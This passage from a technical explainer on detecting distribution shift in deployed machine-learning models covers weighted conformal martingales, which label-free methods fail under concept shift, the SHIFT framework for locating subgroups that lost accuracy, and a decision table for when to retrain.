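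The method uses the reference data to find a cut-off at which few of the flagged inputs are false discoveries, meaning inputs whose error is not high. For example, suppose 10% of reference inputs have a high error, and no more than 20% of flagged inputs are false discoveries. If the monitor now flags 15% of inputs, at least 0.80 × 15% = 12% of inputs have a high error, up from 10%. An always-valid test can then check whether the increase is due to chance.

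The conclusion depends on the 20% limit still holding after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether an alarm in production is reliable without labels. Zhang and colleagues add that label-free monitors typically need many inputs. Predicted errors are also much more useful on some data than on others, as the earlier results for corrupted images and stocks showed.

### Adjusting for a known change in the inputs

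Prinster and colleagues developed weighted conformal martingales in *WATCH* (2025). These let a monitor accept a mild covariate shift and still raise an alarm if something else has changed.

An ordinary conformal test scores each new case, using a measure such as the size of the model's error on it, and computes the share of earlier scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, these shares behave like p-values. A betting test like those for data streams can check whether too many of them are small by tracking a gambler's wealth, which is the martingale.

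Suppose 80 of 100 reference customers are young and have small errors, and 20 are old and have large ones. If a new customer is old and has an error typical of that group, their score is higher than about 90 of the 100, so the p-value is about 0.10. If most new customers are old, many p-values will be about this low and the test will raise an alarm, even though the model works as well for each group as before.

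The weighted version weights each reference case by how much more or less common its inputs have become. If old customers now make up 80% of the total, each old reference customer gets a weight of 4 and each young one a weight of 0.25. The same new customer then has a p-value of about 0.40, which is unremarkable. If errors among old customers grow, p-values become small again despite the weights, and the wealth rises.

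In practice, the monitor has to estimate the weights from the inputs, and it can't do this for customers unlike any in the reference data. According to *Label-Free Detection*, the method adapts to mild covariate shifts and attributes the remaining alarms to either concept shift or extreme covariate shift. The method can detect a pure concept shift only if its scores involve the true outcome, so it needs labels for that.

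### Which methods fail under concept shift

The next table compares the methods when P(Y|X) changes and the inputs don't:

| Method | What it needs during deployment | Can it detect a pure concept shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled sample | Labels | Yes |
| Sequential risk monitoring | A steady supply of labels | Yes |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few labels and a model that guesses the rest | Yes, through the labelled cases |
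| Weighted conformal martingale | Estimated weights, and labels if scores use outcomes | Only with labels |
| Detectron | Training data and repeated training | No |
| D3M | A model with a Bayesian last layer | No |
| CALD | Labelled reference examples and fine-tuning | No |
| Learned error estimator | A second model trained on reference data | No |
| Average confidence | The model's probabilities | No |

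The last five methods use labels only from the reference period. They compute everything about a new batch from its inputs, so they fail for the same reason as any input test.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for CALD. They changed the labels of new batches on ten datasets according to a fixed rule, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, CALD's ability to separate these batches from reference batches hardly changed. On the tenth, CALD detected a slight change in the inputs caused by the sampling method. When they changed class proportions instead, CALD detected the shift well on seven datasets but missed it on the bank and diabetes data, where the inputs of different classes look much alike.

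In prediction-powered monitoring, a few labels help correct the error estimate. After a pure concept shift, the synthetic error on unlabelled cases stays the same, but the true error on labelled cases rises, so the correction raises the estimate.

### Finding the group that lost accuracy

Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The difference may be clinically unimportant overall but large for patients with one disease. Testing every group separately without correcting for multiple tests would raise too many false alarms.

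Their framework, called SHIFT, instead asks a single question about all sufficiently large groups at once. It needs labels from both periods. The user chooses a minimum group size and a tolerated increase in error in advance, so that trivial changes don't trigger alarms. SHIFT then splits the change in error within each group G into the two parts from the error identity:

- the mix effect, which is the change in the average of e(x) within G as its inputs change from the old mix to the new one
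- the outcome effect, which is the average of e′(x) − e(x) over the new inputs in G.

One test checks whether any group has a mix effect above the tolerance, and another does the same for outcome effects.

In the three-segment example, the shares moved from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 while the error rate in segment C rose from 25% to 35%. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. Segment C has an outcome effect of 10 points, so the outcome test should flag a problem if there are enough labels. The largest mix effect is in the group of A and C, where the growth of C raises the average error from 10.7% to 13.6% at the old error rates. This 2.9-point increase is within the tolerance, so the mix test should not flag anything. The company should therefore find out why customers in C have become harder to predict.

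If either test finds a problem, SHIFT looks for the variables that explain it. It tests whether a candidate explanation accounts for the increase in error in every group to within the tolerance. One such explanation is that the change in outcomes depends only on a customer's price plan and previously predicted risk. SHIFT rules out explanations that clearly fail and passes the others to a human expert.

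An explanation that passes this test is still tentative, because with few labels the test will fail to reject many wrong explanations. Features unrelated to the model's errors can also appear responsible for a mix effect, so Singh and colleagues recommend removing them first. In their experiments on real data, targeted corrections based on the results reduced the loss of accuracy. Correcting the model for only one group also avoids changing it for everyone else, for whom it still works.

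### Choosing what to do

Suppose a model's reference error is 10%, and the team tolerates up to 15% and labels 250 random recent cases. If the team finds 25 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 7% to 14%, so error is within the tolerance. If it finds 55 mistakes, the interval runs from 17% to 28%, so error is too high. If it finds 40, the interval runs from 12% to 21%, which includes 15%, so the team needs more labels. If mistakes are serious, it can send more cases to human reviewers while it waits.

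In the first two situations, the labels and the drift test together point to an action:

| | Error steady: 25 mistakes in 250 | Error up: 55 mistakes in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift alarm** | Keep the model. Repair any data fault, and label extra cases from groups that have grown. If the change looks permanent, replace the reference sample. | Repair any data fault before considering retraining. Otherwise, send affected cases to human reviewers, find the group and type of shift responsible, and retrain on recent labelled cases. Return to an older model only if it makes fewer mistakes on the same 250 cases. |
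| **No drift alarm** | Keep the model and continue the monthly labelling. | Check that the rules for labelling haven't changed. If they haven't, suspect a concept shift or an input shift that the test missed. Use human review while collecting enough recent outcomes to retrain, and add any newly discovered cause to the drift test. |
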